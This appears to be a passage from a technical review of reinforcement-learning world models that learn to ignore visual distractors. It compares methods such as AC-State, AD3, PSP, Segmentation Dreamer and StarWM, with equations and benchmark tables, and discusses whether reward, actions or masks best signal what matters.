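In the main test, a real robot arm moved between nine positions for six hours, producing 14,000 images. A television played beside it, lights changed colour, drinking-bird toys bobbed and people walked past. AC-State recovered the nine positions. A decoder trained afterwards on its states drew the arm in the right place and left the television and the lights blank. A one-step inverse model merged three of the positions, as the theory predicts. An autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, merged positions that looked alike.

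This is a good test of filtering because the video was as predictable as the traffic behind the cheetah, but the control task is easy, with nine states and four actions.

In a second experiment, the image showed nine mazes, each with its own randomly moving agent, and the actions controlled only one of the agents. If each maze had 100 positions, the image could show $100^9 = 10^{18}$ arrangements. AC-State found the controlled agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples. In a harder version, a third of the actions sent the agent back to the start, so a random policy had about a 1 in 3,300 chance of going 20 steps without a reset. An agent that used its learned states to plan routes to rarely visited places explored the whole maze in 25,000 samples, while the random policy reached at most a quarter of it. The learned state therefore helped with exploration before any task existed,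 which is evidence against the formation claim, at least in small worlds with discrete states.

### When predicting the action is not enough

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* found two errors in the theory. Lamb and colleagues had claimed that $K$ need be no larger than $D$, the most steps ever needed to get from one state to another by the shortest route. A machine with four states disproves this. From its home state, "left" loops back home through $b$ and $c$, and "right" loops back home through $d$. In the other three states, both actions have the same effect. In this machine, $D = 3$.

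With $K = 3$, AC-State merges $c$ and $d$, even though the agent can choose between them, because its inverse model can predict the first action without distinguishing them. Starting from home, the machine can be in $c$ only after two steps and in $d$ only after one or three, and the model is given the number of steps. After four steps it can be in either, but in $c$ only if the first action was "right" and in $d$ only if it was "left", so a model looking four steps ahead must distinguish them. The paper proves that $K = 2D^2 + D$ is always enough unless the dynamics are periodic. That bound is 21 for this machine, where 4 is enough, but in the worst case the required $K$ does grow with the square of $D$.

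No value of $K$ helps with periodic dynamics, where the agent can return to a state only at multiples of some fixed interval. Suppose that both loops take three steps, one through $\text{left}_1$ and $\text{left}_2$ and the other through $\text{right}_1$ and $\text{right}_2$. After one step the machine is in $\text{left}_1$ or $\text{right}_1$, and after two it is in $\text{left}_2$ or $\text{right}_2$. After three it is home again whichever loop it took, so its state doesn't reveal the first action. The model only has to distinguish left from right, so it merges $\text{left}_1$ with $\text{left}_2$ and $\text{right}_1$ with $\text{right}_2$. It then can't predict whether the machine will be home at the next step.

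The corrected method, ACDF, adds a second loss, in which a network $g$ predicts the next encoded state from the current one and the action:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P(a_t \mid f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln g(f(x_{t+1}) \mid f(x_t), a_t)\big].$$

In the periodic example, the merged state "left" leads to itself half the time and home half the time, so the average loss for predictions from that state is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Splitting the state in two reduces this loss to zero. The second term is a self-prediction loss, which would collapse the encoder if used alone. Here the action loss prevents collapse, and the self-prediction loss makes the encoder learn distinctions that the action loss misses.

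Both methods learned a usable encoder in all 20 training runs on the nine mazes. On a periodic version, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF in 19. The paper calls the failures "edge cases" because a single state in which the agent can stay put is enough for AC-State to work with $K = D$. The new loss also reduced the data needed in simulations where AC-State also works.

### A second body in the background

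Traffic looks nothing like a cheetah, so a network might separate the two by appearance. *AD3* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) removed this clue by adding a second body of the same kind to the image, which replays movements recorded in an earlier experiment. The agent controls only one of the bodies, which can be identified only from the agent's actions and the reward.

AD3 keeps TIA's task model and distractor model but infers a separate action for the distractor. One network takes two successive frames and the agent's real action, and outputs a short code. A second network predicts the next frame from the current one, the real action and the code. The real action already explains the agent's own movement, so the code has to describe whatever else changed. The code must be short, because otherwise it could copy the next frame. In the two-body tests it has only $4^4 = 256$ possible values.

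AD3 then trains the task model with the real action and the distractor model with the code. The reward loss and the policy use only the task model's latent state, and AD3 no longer needs TIA's adversarial loss. These are the average scores over four runs with a second body in the image.

| Task | Dreamer | TIA | Denoised MDP | AD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 540 ± 109 | 474 ± 251 | 521 ± 128 | 653 ± 130 |
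| Walker Run | 330 ± 51 | 264 ± 42 | 157 ± 41 | 435 ± 85 |
| Finger Spin | 448 ± 44 | 352 ± 264 | 480 ± 46 | 515 ± 228 |
| Hopper Hop | 92 ± 54 | 51 ± 53 | 53 ± 26 | 99 ± 31 |

AD3 has the highest average on every task, though its lead on Finger Spin and Hopper Hop is well within the variation between runs. Dreamer, which stores everything, beat TIA on all four tasks. A second body adds little detail to an image, so Dreamer's result here fits the view that it fails on driving videos because they use up its capacity. With driving videos, Dreamer scored 151 on Cheetah Run, while AD3 scored 658.

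A further experiment is more informative because it changed only the action that the distractor model receives. When the distractor model received the second body's true recorded actions, the two models separated the bodies almost perfectly on Cheetah Run and Walker Run. They did about as well when it received the inferred code. When it received the agent's own action, the models swapped roles and the task model lost the body it was meant to track. When it received no action, the task model kept both bodies.

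All four versions had the same reward loss on the task model, so reward alone did not separate the two bodies. The difference probably comes from the KL term, which gives a small penalty for storing the second body in a model that knows that body's actions and a large one in a model that doesn't. This strongly supports the signal claim, but AD3 is not evidence that a model can do without reward.

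### Subtracting what all actions have in common

Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, leave the distractor in the latent state and separate out the effect of the action. Their model, AD-JEPA, predicts the next latent state as

$$\hat z_{t+1} = B(z_t) + \big[\Delta(z_t, a_t) - \bar\Delta(z_t)\big],$$

where $B$ predicts what happens regardless of the action, $\Delta$ is an adjustment for the action, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average adjustment over all possible actions.

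Suppose the latent state has one number for the agent's position and one for traffic, and that $\Delta$ is $(-1, 3)$ for "left" and $(1, 3)$ for "right". Subtracting the average, $(0, 3)$, leaves $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. The traffic component is now zero for both actions, so $B$ has to predict traffic. Any part of $\Delta$ that is the same for every action cancels this way, whatever the network's weights. With continuous actions, the model averages over 16 sampled actions, and the shared part still cancels exactly.

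The model trains on recorded images and actions without reward. Both the subtraction and a further loss make it attend to actions. This loss requires the prediction for the true action to match the next image better than predictions for other actions do. Li and colleagues used the same losses in the versions without subtraction, so comparing versions with and without it still isolates its effect.

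Li and colleagues first tested AD-JEPA in a grid of four rooms with up to 60 cells that changed independently of the agent. They used linear probes to measure what each part of the prediction contained, scoring them by $R^2$, the share of the variation that a probe explains. With 30 changing cells, a probe on the action part explained 73% of the variation in the agent's movement with the subtraction and none without it. A planner using AD-JEPA reached its goal in 92% to 93% of attempts with 10 to 60 changing cells, while one using an ordinary predictor fell to 57%. But they attribute this improvement to splitting the predictor in two, not to the subtraction.

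The subtraction also works on models that are already trained. On frozen RePo and TIA models trained with video backgrounds, probes could recover almost nothing about the body's physical state from the raw change that the model predicted for an action. After subtracting the average over actions, the probes explained 19% to 52% of the variation. A model's raw predictions can therefore look insensitive to actions even when they contain this information.

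AD-JEPA is weak evidence about what a latent state must discard, because the model keeps the distractor and moves it to another part of the prediction. It also hasn't led to better control on harder tasks. On the Control Suite, the agent fell short of what Li and colleagues had defined in advance as success, even with four times as much training and 32 times as much planning. They suspect errors build up over long predictions.

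### Planning only on the controllable part

*CF-JEPA* goes further and hides the uncontrollable part from the planner. Its encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, of which 128 are meant for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. Four losses train it:

- Separate networks predict the next value of each part, and only the network for the controllable part receives the action.
- An inverse model infers the action from two successive controllable parts.
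- A second inverse model tries to infer the action from the uncontrollable parts, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
- SIGReg prevents ordinary collapse.

The agent then searches for actions that bring the controllable part close to that of a goal image. The distractors were coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image at constant speed and never covered the task. The comparison included LeWM, which uses only the prediction loss and SIGReg, and SMWM, which replaces SIGReg with an inverse model on the whole latent state. This table gives success rates, with the clean scores for LeWM and SMWM taken from their own papers.

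| Task | LeWM, clean | SMWM, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWM, two rectangles | SMWM, two rectangles | CF-JEPA, two rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| PushT | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cube | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Adding two small rectangles to the image ruined LeWM's performance, which fits the earlier finding that SIGReg doesn't stop a model from encoding whatever is easiest to predict. The inverse model accounts for most of the recovery, because SMWM did as well as CF-JEPA on three of the four tasks without splitting the latent state. Splitting it helped on Reacher, where the thin arm covers few pixels, and when the image contained more rectangles. With 64 rectangles on PushT, SMWM succeeded in 27% of attempts and CF-JEPA in 57%. With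 32 on TwoRoom, SMWM succeeded in 46% and CF-JEPA in 82%.

The Cube result is weak evidence about vision. Success didn't change when the experimenters hid the scene completely or pointed the camera away from the robot, because the controller needed only the goal image. The MuJoCo agents in the 2018 tests had also learned to move without using what they saw. Another robot task required the agent to see the arm's pose. With 16 rectangles in the image, CF-JEPA got within 3 centimetres of the goal in 53% of attempts, compared with 38% for SMWM.

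CF-JEPA did better on PushT with rectangles than without them. The paper attributes this to SIGReg, which forces both parts of the latent state to contain something. A clean PushT image contains nothing uncontrollable, so some useful information ends up in the part the planner ignores. Probes support this explanation, since the controllable part encoded the block's position and angle better in the model trained with rectangles. The division is therefore partly a design choice that may not suit the scene, like the weights Fu and colleagues had to tune for TIA.

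### What matters but can't be controlled

AC-State's guarantee covers optimal behaviour only if the reward doesn't depend on the background. A traffic light breaks this condition. Suppose a light is red half the time, crossing earns 1 on green and −10 on red, and turning back earns 0. A driver who sees the light can cross on green and turn back on red, which earns 0.5 on average. A driver who doesn't see it would earn −4.5 on average by crossing, so the best choice is always to turn back. The light doesn't change how the car moves, so AC-State would discard it if the training data came from random driving.

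The same problem affects Reacher Easy, a standard benchmark task. The arm can't move the ball it has to reach, and the ball doesn't affect the arm's movement, so a model that keeps only what the agent can control would lose the target. Planning towards a goal image avoids this because the image shows the arm already in the right place. But a single goal image can't express a rule such as "cross only on green".

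Oncoming cars belong to the controllable state under Lamb and colleagues' definition, as other obstacles do, because a car that hits the agent changes how the agent moves. A particular method may still fail to keep them. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, linear probes could not detect the cars in AD-JEPA's action part, but explained about 87% of their variation from the full latent state. A planner that used only the action part would probably walk into the traffic, while one that used the whole state could avoid it. This remains a prediction, because Li and colleagues report control gains only in the gridworld.

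One solution is to let the policy see the uncontrollable part again. *AD3* suggests doing this for a short period of training if a distractor might become relevant. The policy then needs some other signal to learn when the light matters, and reward is the obvious candidate.

The training data can also supply that signal. If a competent driver had gathered the data, $\pi(a)$ in the formula above would depend on the light and would no longer cancel. The light would then help predict the action, so training would encourage the encoder to keep it. The driver's knowledge of the task would reach the model through the actions. CF-JEPA's losses use no reward, but its PushT data came from expert demonstrations and its Reacher data came from a SAC agent, which learns from reward.

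### What can be controlled but doesn't matter

An action-based signal also keeps details the task doesn't need. A robot in a kitchen with 20 light switches can set them in $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations, and AC-State is guaranteed to distinguish all of them even if the task is to open one drawer. Separating out the background was supposed to prevent this growth in the number of states, but objects the agent can control bring it back. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that their finite set of states makes it infeasible to handle a robot that interacts with many objects.

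Distractors that move in response to the agent's actions are just as hard. Li and colleagues made the moving cells in their gridworld depend on the agent's action, so they no longer cancelled in the subtraction. The probe on the action part then explained none of the agent's movement, and the planner's success rate fell to 55–57% for every version of the model. A reward for reaching the goal could in principle distinguish the agent from these cells, because the cells don't affect that reward.

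## Changing what the model is asked to redraw (2024–2026)

Reconstruction protects a model against collapse but uses up its capacity on moving backgrounds, because every pixel counts equally. Since 2024, several groups have kept the decoder and changed how much each pixel counts. Most of their losses are versions of

$$\sum_i w_i\,(\hat x_i - x_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the true value of pixel $i$, $\hat x_i$ is the value that the model draws, and $w_i$ is a weight. In Dreamer every weight is 1. A mask could give the cheetah a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. Some methods instead black out part of the picture that the model has to redraw, which has a similar effect.

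Any such method needs a rule for choosing the weights, and that rule is its relevance signal. The rule can use reward, the agent's actions or a person's knowledge of the task.

### Weighting pixels by their effect on the policy

Policy-Shaped Prediction (PSP), which Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) introduced in *Policy-shaped prediction*, takes the weights from the agent's own policy. It changes how DreamerV3 trains its world model and leaves the rest of the agent alone. For each training image, PSP does the following:

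1. It adds up the numbers in the policy's average action to get a single number $a$, and computes the gradient $\partial a/\partial x_i$, which measures how much $a$ would change if pixel $i$ changed slightly.
2. It caps the largest 1% of these gradients.
3. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a pretrained network that outlines objects in images, to divide the picture into segments. Every pixel then gets the average size of the gradients in its segment, because the raw gradients vary a lot between neighbouring pixels.
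4. It rescales the results to average 1, which gives $W'_i$, and mixes them with a uniform weight: $w_i = 0.9\,W'_i + 0.1$.

In the earlier invented example, the animal covered 3% of the image and contributed 3.7 nats to the loss, while the background contributed 119. If the policy's gradients were ten times as large on the animal as on the background, PSP would give the animal's pixels a weight of about 7.2 and the background's about 0.8. The animal would then contribute about 27 nats and the background about 96. If the policy ignored the background completely, the weights would be 30 and 0.1, and the contributions would be 111 and 12 nats.

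PSP therefore filters well only once the policy ignores most of the background. An untrained policy has nearly random gradients, and a model that redrew only what such a policy attends to might never allow a better one to be learned. The uniform weight of 0.1 keeps the rest of the scene in the model while the policy learns. Without it, scores rose more slowly at the start of training.

Reward reaches the world model indirectly here. The critic learns from reward, the policy learns from the critic, and the policy's gradients set the weights in the reconstruction loss. That loss supplies the detail, such as the angle of each leg, and reward influences only where detail matters. The model also keeps DreamerV3's reward prediction loss.

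An earlier method, VaGraM, weighted a model's errors by the gradient of the value function, but only for tasks without images. Hutson and colleagues expected the policy's gradient to carry more information, because the value may depend mainly on simple cues, such as whether the agent has flipped over, while the best action may depend on how far a leg is from the ground. One weakness of their version is the sum in the first step. If brightening a pixel raises the force at one joint and lowers it equally at another, the effects cancel and the pixel looks irrelevant.

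PSP also has an adversarial action head, a small network that learns to predict the agent's previous action from the encoding of the current image. The encoder learns to make this prediction fail, because the latent state receives the action directly and the same information in the image is redundant. AC-State also uses action prediction, but its encoder learns to keep whatever reveals the action.

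### A background that the agent's actions change

Hutson and colleagues also built a test with a distractor that responds to the agent. They made 2,500 backgrounds, each a 16 by 16 grid of randomly coloured cells. The time step (625 possible values) and the first number of the agent's last action (sorted into four ranges) determine which background appears. The backgrounds are completely predictable but contain no useful information for the agent.

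The table shows that these backgrounds can distinguish the main relevance signals, unlike driving videos, where action-based and reward-based filters would both discard the traffic.

| Part of the image | Predictable | Depends on the agent's actions | Matters for the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random picture at every step | no | no | no |
| Driving video | partly | no | no |
| The 2,500 backgrounds | yes | yes | no |
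| The cheetah's legs | mostly | yes | yes |

Only reward distinguishes these backgrounds from the legs. A model that keeps whatever it can predict would keep both, as would one that keeps whatever the agent can affect. An inverse model could even use the background to infer part of the action.

The backgrounds also take up capacity, mostly in the networks. Recording which of 2,500 pictures comes next takes only about 11 bits of the latent state, but the networks have to memorise the pictures themselves, which contain 1.92 million colour values. Dreamer's KL term doesn't push the backgrounds out of the latent state, because the model can predict them.

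Hutson and colleagues trained each agent three times per task. DrQ-v2 in this table is a model-free agent that learns its encoder from reward using randomly shifted images. The driving videos were grayscale.

| Agent | Cheetah Run, plain | Cheetah Run, driving videos | Cheetah Run, action-driven | Hopper Stand, plain | Hopper Stand, driving videos | Hopper Stand, action-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
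| DreamerV3 | 521 | 244 | 158 ± 46 | 867 | 174 | 5 ± 4 |
| DreamerPro | 908 | 179 | 40 ± 9 | 890 | 562 | 4 ± 1 |
| TIA | 774 | 549 | 200 ± 204 | 298 | 201 | 1 ± 0 |
| Denoised MDP | 763 | 397 | 7 ± 4 | 898 | 13 | 2 ± 3 |
| PSP | 712 | 409 | 383 ± 24 | 866 | 418 | 129 ± 216 |
| DrQ-v2 | 736 | 364 | 565 ± 36 | 753 | 781 | 210 ± 354 |

The two agents that did best with the action-driven backgrounds were those whose encoders are shaped most by reward. On Cheetah Run, DrQ-v2 kept 77% of its plain score and PSP kept 54%, while DreamerV3 kept 30% and Denoised MDP 1%. Denoised MDP sorts information by whether the action affects it, so its objective did not push these backgrounds into its distractor part. It redrew the backgrounds faithfully but not the cheetah.

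Only one of PSP's three runs learned Hopper Stand, but none of the other model-based agents' 12 runs did. DrQ-v2's large spread suggests it also succeeded in only some runs. With driving videos, PSP beat DreamerV3 on both tasks, but TIA beat PSP on Cheetah Run, and DrQ-v2 and DreamerPro beat it on Hopper Stand.

DreamerV3 learned an effective policy when Hutson and colleagues showed the same 2,500 pictures in random order, so clutter alone doesn't explain its failure. This fits the earlier result that white noise harmed Dreamer much less than video did.

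### How much of PSP's gain comes from reward

The ablations on Cheetah Run complicate this. Each row of the table is PSP with some parts removed, and the last row is DreamerV3.

| Gradients that set the pixel weights | Averaged within segments | Action head | Plain | Action-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | yes | yes | 712 | 383 |
| Policy | yes | no | 654 | 231 |
| Policy | no | yes | 742 | 188 |
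| Policy | no | no | 418 | 379 |
| Value | no | no | 382 | 446 |
| None | no | yes | 674 | 324 |
| None | no | no | 521 | 158 |

DreamerV3's score on the action-driven backgrounds rose from 158 to 379 with only the policy's gradients added, and to 446 with only the value function's gradients. This is good evidence that reward can act as a filter. But the action head alone, without pixel weights, raised the score to 324. The head trains the encoder to drop information about the last action, which is half of what determines the background. So in this test, a penalty that doesn't use reward produced much of the same improvement. It would probably help less with a distractor that depended on actions from several steps earlier.

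Combining the parts helped mainly on the plain background, where the versions with only gradient weights did worse than DreamerV3. Hutson and colleagues suggest that a policy trained only on an unchanging background can be very sensitive to changes in it, which makes raw gradients misleading. The results don't show that the policy's gradients are better than the value function's, because the value version scored 446 with a standard deviation of 127 over three runs.

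PSP also trains slowly, at 5 frames per second compared with 19 for DreamerV3, and computing the policy's gradients accounts for most of the difference. Hutson and colleagues acknowledge that PSP may make the world model more specific to one task. When they switched a trained agent from Walker Run to Walker Stand, it adapted quickly, but both tasks depend on the same body.

### Masks from prior knowledge

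In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) let a person choose the relevant objects. Their Segmentation Dreamer trains DreamerV3's decoder to redraw the image with everything irrelevant painted black. The encoder still receives the full image, so the agent doesn't need masks after training. Tomar and colleagues had already tried this idea on one task in 2021.

The masks come either from the simulator or from a pretrained segmenter adapted with one, five or ten labelled examples. The segmenter's harmful mistakes are those that leave out something relevant. If the mask often misses the cheetah's foot, the model learns to leave the foot out too. Segmentation Dreamer therefore has a second decoder that predicts the mask, and the reconstruction loss skips any pixel that this decoder marks as relevant but the segmenter doesn't. With masks from a single labelled example,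 skipping these pixels raised the score from 486 to 619 on Cheetah Run and from 557 to 730 on Walker Run.

Kim and colleagues tested the agents on six Control Suite tasks with colour driving videos as backgrounds, with four runs per task. DreamerV3 failed on all six. With the simulator's masks, it matched its plain-background performance in most tasks. The reward loss was the same with and without masks, so the improvement came from changing what the decoder had to redraw. With masks from a segmenter, Segmentation Dreamer also did better overall than DreamerPro, RePo, TIA and TD-MPC2.

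Segmentation Dreamer's advantage was clearest when reward was sparse. In a version of Cartpole Swingup that gives reward only while the pole is upright, it averaged a score of 521 with driving videos in the background, using masks from one labelled example. None of the four methods it was compared with solved the task. TIA and RePo use reward to identify what is relevant, so they have little information about relevance until the agent first succeeds, whereas masks are available from the first step. Segmentation Dreamer also outperformed the other methods on robot-manipulation tasks that gave a reward only for success.

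Kim and colleagues believe theirs is the first model-based agent to learn from sparse rewards with visual distractions. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had trained an agent on sparse Cartpole with video distractions in 2021, but it used its dynamics model only to train the encoder and to compute a curiosity bonus.

Cheetah Run was the only task where the agent scored clearly below the plain-background score even with the simulator's masks. Kim and colleagues had marked the cheetah's body as relevant but not the ground under it, although contact with the ground determines how the cheetah moves. When they added the ground to the mask, the agent learned faster and came closer to the plain-background score. They changed only what they marked as relevant and kept the reward and the videos the same.

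### Learning from video without actions or rewards

*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) uses masks with latent action models, which learn without reward from videos that don't record the agent's actions. An inverse model takes two frames and outputs a short code, the latent action, for what happened between them. A forward model redraws the next frame from the current frame and the code. Afterwards, a policy learns to imitate the codes, and a small network learns from a limited number of labelled examples to translate them into real actions.

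A moving background spoils this because the forward model has to redraw the background too. The code is its only source of information about what changed, so the code ends up describing the traffic. Their method, MaskLAM, counts errors only on the agent's pixels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\lVert M_{t+1}\rVert_1}\,\big\lVert M_{t+1}\odot(\hat o_{t+1}-o_{t+1})\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next frame, $\hat o_{t+1}$ is the model's version of it, and $M_{t+1}$ is 1 on the agent and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixelwise multiplication, and $\lVert M_{t+1}\rVert_1$ is the number of agent pixels. Because the loss covers only those pixels, recording the traffic in the code can no longer lower it. The masks come from SAM 2.1, a version of SAM for video, which needs a box around the agent in the first frame.

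Both models still receive the whole frame. Fechner and colleagues argue that a person can easily point out the agent but can't list in advance every object it might touch. On their benchmarks, though, hiding the background from the models worked about as well as leaving it out of the loss.

They compared MaskLAM with the standard method, LAPO, and with LAOM-Labels, which also learns from 128,000 true action labels in the first stage. Scores are given as a fraction of the performance of the expert agents that recorded the data, averaged over three runs. Both benchmarks had moving video backgrounds, and the four Control Suite tasks also had a moving camera and changing colours.

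| Method | Control Suite, plain | Control Suite, distractors | 10 robot-arm tasks, plain | 10 robot-arm tasks, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 24% | 8% | 85% | 64% |
| MaskLAM, simulator masks | 51% | 38% | 83% | 84% |
| MaskLAM, SAM 2.1 masks | 49% | 36% | 83% | 83% |
| LAOM-Labels | 61% | 57% | 73% | 78% |

Off-the-shelf masks worked nearly as well as perfect ones. MaskLAM was also fairly robust to errors at the edges of a mask. When Fechner and colleagues shrank or grew the masks on the robot-arm tasks by up to three pixels, MaskLAM's codes still matched the true actions better than the codes from the methods without labels. On the Control Suite, LAOM-Labels did much better than MaskLAM, so knowing the true actions helped more there than knowing where the agent was.

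MaskLAM uses no reward at any stage of training. But its videos, like CF-JEPA's data, came from skilled agents, so information about the task still reached the final policy through the behaviour it copied.

### Learning where to look from actions

A network can also learn the mask. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) divide each image into 8 by 8 squares. A small network uses DreamerV3's previous latent state to predict which squares will matter, and the agent dims the others before the image reaches the encoder. The decoder redraws only the dimmed version. A penalty on the total amount of attention encourages the network to select few squares.

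These losses alone would favour dimming everything, because a black image is easy to redraw. An inverse model prevents this by inferring the agent's action from the change between two successive encodings, so the attention has to stay on something that reveals the action. On Cheetah Run, the attention settled on the legs and mostly left out the torso. Without the inverse model, it spread out over the image and scores fell substantially.

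The distracting test replaced the background with a random video frame at every step. Scores are averages over five runs after 500,000 simulator steps.

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, random frames | TaskSense, random frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 849 | 865 | 125 | 140 |
| Cheetah Run | 885 | 755 | 267 | 402 |
| Hopper Hop | 266 | 221 | 1 | 2 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 966 | 972 |
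| Walker Walk | 963 | 959 | 738 | 894 |
| Walker Run | 724 | 474 | 286 | 531 |

TaskSense clearly beat DreamerV3 on three of the six distracting tasks. On Cartpole Swingup and Hopper Hop both agents failed, and on Walker Stand the random frames hardly hurt either agent. Islam and Huber conclude that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 on nearly all the plain tasks, but it scored 35% lower on Walker Run and 15% lower on Cheetah Run. They report no spread between runs for these scores and compare TaskSense only with DreamerV3.

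Islam and Huber consider random frames harder than ordinary video. This is doubtful for Dreamer-style models, since the results with white noise and with the shuffled backgrounds in the PSP experiments suggest the opposite. Testing with random frames also can't show whether TaskSense would ignore a predictable video. Action-driven backgrounds would probably be a worse problem, because they would help the inverse model infer the action. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they equate "control-relevant" with "task-relevant", and that the attention may select the wrong features when the two differ.

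### The same model with and without reward

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Their model, StarWM, also adds attention to DreamerV3, but uses it inside the encoder to select which features enter the latent state. The rest go to a separate network that helps redraw the image but takes no part in predicting the future. This resembles TIA's division into task and distractor models, except that StarWM divides the image by location.

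Two losses train the attention. An inverse-model loss favours whatever the agent's actions change, and a contrastive loss favours features that are similar in successive frames and different from those in other examples. Stop-gradients prevent all other losses from affecting the attention. A variant, StarWM-R, differs only in also training the attention with a reward prediction loss.

The default version still uses reward on the Control Suite, because DreamerV3's usual reward loss trains the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues also built a test with no reward, in which four actions change the colour, shape and size of an object in front of a video. The object's position changes at random at every step. StarWM's latent state kept the colour, shape and size almost perfectly over 15 predicted steps and discarded most of the information about position. DreamerV3 recorded the position precisely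 but lost the shape as it predicted further ahead. When the object moved along a predictable path, StarWM kept its position too.

When the background was a random video frame at every step, the default version did best on five of six Control Suite tasks, with three runs per task. When the video played in order, R2-Dreamer, a recent agent without a decoder, did best on most tasks. StarWM-R matched or beat R2-Dreamer on the tasks where the default version was furthest behind.

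The gap was largest when the task depended on something the agent doesn't control directly, such as the target in Reacher or the ball in Ball in Cup, where the agent moves a cup to catch a ball on a string.

| Task | Background | StarWM | StarWM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | random frames | 690 | 657 |
| Reacher | video in order | 391 | 789 |
| Ball in Cup | random frames | 98 | 303 |
| Ball in Cup | video in order | 114 | 304 |

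Like AC-State's loss, the inverse model doesn't train the attention to keep the Reacher target. The contrastive loss does, because the target stays still within an episode and changes between episodes. But a video that plays in order also looks similar from one frame to the next and differs between episodes, so the contrastive loss can lead the attention to keep the video instead. The ball moves too much within an episode for the contrastive loss to favour it with either background.

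Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn from images and actions alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters to the task, and that reward supplies this information. The Reacher result strongly supports this, because adding one reward loss doubled the score with the same architecture and videos. Zhang and colleagues also say that StarWM-R recovers all the failures, which overstates the Ball in Cup result. StarWM-R's score of about 300 there is three times the default version's but far below the 967 that Dreamer reached on a plain background in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

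### Whether a mask replaces reward

A pretrained segmenter outlines objects but doesn't rank them by importance. PSP and Segmentation Dreamer can both use versions of SAM, but they determine importance differently. In PSP, SAM segments the whole image, and the policy's gradients, which depend on reward, determine how much each segment counts. In Segmentation Dreamer, a person chooses the relevant objects, and the segmenter finds them in each new frame.

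The segmenter's quality still affects how well the signal works. On Hopper Stand with grayscale driving videos, PSP scored 418 with the original SAM, 187 with the smallest version of SAM 2, and 465 with a larger version of SAM 2. Hutson and colleagues suggest that the smallest version had trouble telling the platform from the video.

A mask can replace reward in deciding what the model stores. Segmentation Dreamer is good evidence for this, because it used the same reward loss as the DreamerV3 agent that failed. The agent still learned its policy from reward, though, and the people who chose which objects the mask included knew what the reward depended on, so the mask gave the model information about the reward before the agent had earned any. For example, their mask for Reacher Easy included the target as well as the arm, while StarWM's attention missed the target when it had no reward signal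 and the video played in order.

MaskLAM needs less human knowledge, because someone only has to point out the agent. This was enough for four locomotion tasks and ten tasks in which a robot arm copied an expert. Pointing out the agent wouldn't indicate which of several objects the arm should pick up, although the models can still use the rest of the frame.

Human judgement takes little effort when the relevant objects are few and familiar, and one to ten labelled images were enough for Segmentation Dreamer. Kim and colleagues note that this approach doesn't extend easily to driving, where obstacles matter but nobody can list them all in advance. They also exclude Atari games, where it is hard to say which parts of the screen are relevant. A collision penalty covers every kind of obstacle without a list, but the agent can learn from it only by hitting some of them or from recorded collisions.
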